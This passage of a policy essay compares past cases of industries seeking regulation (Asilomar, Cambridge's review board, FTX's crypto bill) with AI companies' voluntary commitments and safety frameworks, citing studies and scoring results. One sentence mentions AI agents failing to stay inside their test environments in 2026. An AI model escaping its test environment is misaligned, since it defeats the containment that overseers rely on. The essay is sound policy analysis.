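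In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger, with weakened bacteria and sealed rooms for riskier experiments. The NIH published safety rules that its grant recipients had to follow in June 1976, nearly two years after scientists had called for a pause in some experiments in a public letter. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them.

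The biologists were worried about an accident, but they also wanted to keep control of their field. Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the organisers defined the problem narrowly as containing microbes, which experts could solve. The meeting left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Scientists gained a good deal, because research continued under rules they had largely written, which the NIH relaxed as the feared accidents failed to happen. The public gained some protection, though perhaps from a smaller danger than people believed at the time.

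Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted more say over recombinant DNA research, and in the summer of 1976 their city council paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, to review them. Within about six months the board recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which the council wrote into law in February 1977. The board members had no training in molecular biology, but they reached a sensible decision in less time than the NIH took to write its guidelines.

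Like Berg's group, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were asking their own field to prepare restraints. But most of the biologists worked at universities and had no product to sell, and the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's funding. No agency has similar power over OpenAI or Google. Companies already dominate frontier AI, and Berg argued in 2008 that this kind of meeting works only while publicly funded scientists still lead a field, before companies dominate it.

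### FTX and the crypto bill

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, spent much of 2022 asking Congress to regulate crypto exchanges. He supported a bill that Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced that August. It would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and made exchanges keep customers' money separate from their own.

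A law would have made it easier for FTX to win American customers, and the CFTC had only about a sixth of the budget of the other likely regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other crypto developers accused Bankman-Fried of trying to burden his competitors, the "decentralised" exchanges that run on software without a company in charge. These are familiar motives for seeking regulation, but nobody outside the company knew about FTX's main problem, which was that it was lending its customers' money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

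FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The bill died with that Congress, so nobody gained the protections Bankman-Fried had publicly asked for. Within days of the bankruptcy, he agreed in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that his support for regulation had been "just PR". A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Prosecutors said he had used more than $100 million of customers' money for political donations.

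A fraudster's support for the bill doesn't show that the bill was bad. The CFTC already supervised LedgerX, one of FTX's American businesses, and required it to keep customers' money separate from its own. The agency's chairman told the Senate in December 2022 that this money was safe. The same rule might have protected other FTX customers, but most of the losses were at FTX's exchange in the Bahamas, which an American law might not have reached.

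No AI laboratory has been accused of anything similar, and the laboratories' warnings about their own technology are hard to explain as a cover for theft. FTX is relevant because politicians and journalists took Bankman-Fried's willingness to be regulated as a sign of good character, when they would have learned far more by inspecting the company's accounts.

### Do private promises weaken public action?

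Three weeks before FTX went bankrupt, its founder published a set of standards that he hoped the whole crypto industry would adopt. Such voluntary rules may reduce demand for compulsory ones. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, activists recruited with the help of the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

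The result for officials matters most, because they write the rules. A legislator's staff will probably hear about a company's safety policy even if voters never do, and can cite it as a reason to work on something else.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) describes a survey experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, conducted around the time of a national referendum on companies' conduct in other countries. About 60% initially supported government intervention. Voluntary measures reduced that support, but only credible ones reduced it substantially. Even a small reduction can matter in a close vote. In the November 2020 referendum, 50.7% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because most cantons rejected it.

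Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) suggest that announcing a voluntary change in corporate practice, such as selling only eggs from cage-free hens, can instead increase support for a law requiring it, though the effect depends on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement alerts people to a problem they had not thought of as a matter for government.

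These findings are compatible. People may think the problem is under control when a whole industry makes a modest promise, whereas a company that changes its own practice and asks for a law shows that the practice is affordable and that its competitors have not adopted it. The joint White House commitments of 2023 look more like the industry-wide promises that reduced demand for regulation in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which required practices it already followed, looks more like the changes that Dana and Nadler studied. But these experiments were all about subjects other than AI, so the comparison is a guess.

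Any reassurance the commitments gave the American public has not lasted. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% said that the rules AI companies propose for themselves are mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they are mainly designed to protect the public, and a third did not feel they knew enough to answer.

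Most people will accept a middle option, so the results of such polls depend partly on who chooses that option. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, offered voters required safeguards as an alternative to both no regulation and a ban, and they preferred the safeguards. Philip Morris's pollsters used a similar method in 2001. They asked people to choose between no further regulation and regulating tobacco nearly out of existence, then offered a compromise close to the company's own plan, which 70% accepted. The question about voluntary and required review avoids this problem because it offers no middle option.

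### How well AI companies keep their promises

A promise that weakens pressure for a law does less damage if the company keeps it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by summer 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

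OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. The average was 53%. Scores varied a lot by subject, and some are easier to interpret than others.

| Promise | Average score | Problem with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that do not make such models pass automatically |
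| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Few, since companies have good reason to advertise rewards |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Companies may keep good security secret |
| Share safety information with governments | 12.5% | Sharing counts only if there is public evidence of it |

The last row is one part of a broader promise to share information. The paper also gives an average score of 22.9% for the security of model weights, but the average cannot exceed 21%, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two thirds.

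These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise or just not disclosed what it did, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could also raise its score by writing a better web page. OpenAI's score of 83% did not guarantee that its agents would stay inside their test environments in 2026. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed what companies did, since some would have tested their models anyway.

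In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

That is a demanding standard for a young industry, but companies could do much better just by copying each other. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who may overrule a decision to release a model. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and copying a rival's audit arrangements should be much easier than finding a new way to control a superhuman model.

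The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than the scores. Many companies write that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure their risk against what competitors are doing, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

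DuPont's 1975 promise had the same flaw. It depended on "reputable" evidence, and DuPont decided what was reputable, so the three senators could embarrass the company but not show that it had broken the promise.

This also limits laws such as SB 53 that hold developers to their own frameworks. A court can check whether a company kept a commitment to stop training when a model passes a particular test, but a company whose framework says only that it may consider stopping can carry on and still comply with the law. A legislature that turns voluntary promises into legal duties therefore needs to specify what those promises must contain, or let an agency do so.

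### Conditions that went with better outcomes

The precedents that worked out better had some things in common, although none had all of them in full.

| Case | Evidence from outside | Rival advocates | Public body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Strong | Environmental groups and senators | US environmental agency and international expert panels | Near-total ban on CFCs |
| Asilomar | Little at first | Few at the meeting; later, residents of Cambridge | NIH, with its own scientists and control of grants | Guidelines and no known disaster |
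| Philip Morris | Strong on smoking, weaker on new products | Health groups, which disagreed about the compromise | FDA, with industry fees but slowed by lawsuits | Broad powers, some delayed or unused |
| FTX | None on its accounts | Other crypto developers | CFTC, with no power over the main exchange | No law, and large losses |

Independent evidence seems to have mattered most for DuPont, since the NASA panel achieved within three weeks what a promise and a letter from three senators had not. Philip Morris evidently understood the value of such evidence too. When the FDA commissioned an outside report on less harmful tobacco products in 1999, the company looked for ways to influence it, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration*.

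Health groups visibly changed the tobacco law, and without them Congress might have passed something much closer to what the company wanted in 2001. But the fight over menthol shows that such groups have to stay involved after a law passes, when there is less publicity and the companies still have lawyers. An agency's capacity also needs protecting. The tobacco law funds the FDA's work with fees from the companies, but Glantz and colleagues noted that the fees would stop rising with inflation after 2019. At 3% inflation, a fixed fee loses about a fifth of its value in seven years.

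This evidence is suggestive at best. Three conditions, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, and four cases cover at most half of them. The cases also differ in other ways that could explain the results. DuPont had a substitute to sell, the danger at Asilomar may have been small, and FTX was a fraud. People remember these cases because they ended in a famous success, scandal or compromise, so the sample leaves out ordinary requests for regulation.

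A fairer test would cover every industry that asked Congress for regulation over a few decades, including those whose requests failed. It would assess the outside evidence available before each outcome was known. Until someone does this, a laboratory that cites the Montreal Protocol and a critic who cites Philip Morris are each relying on a single example.
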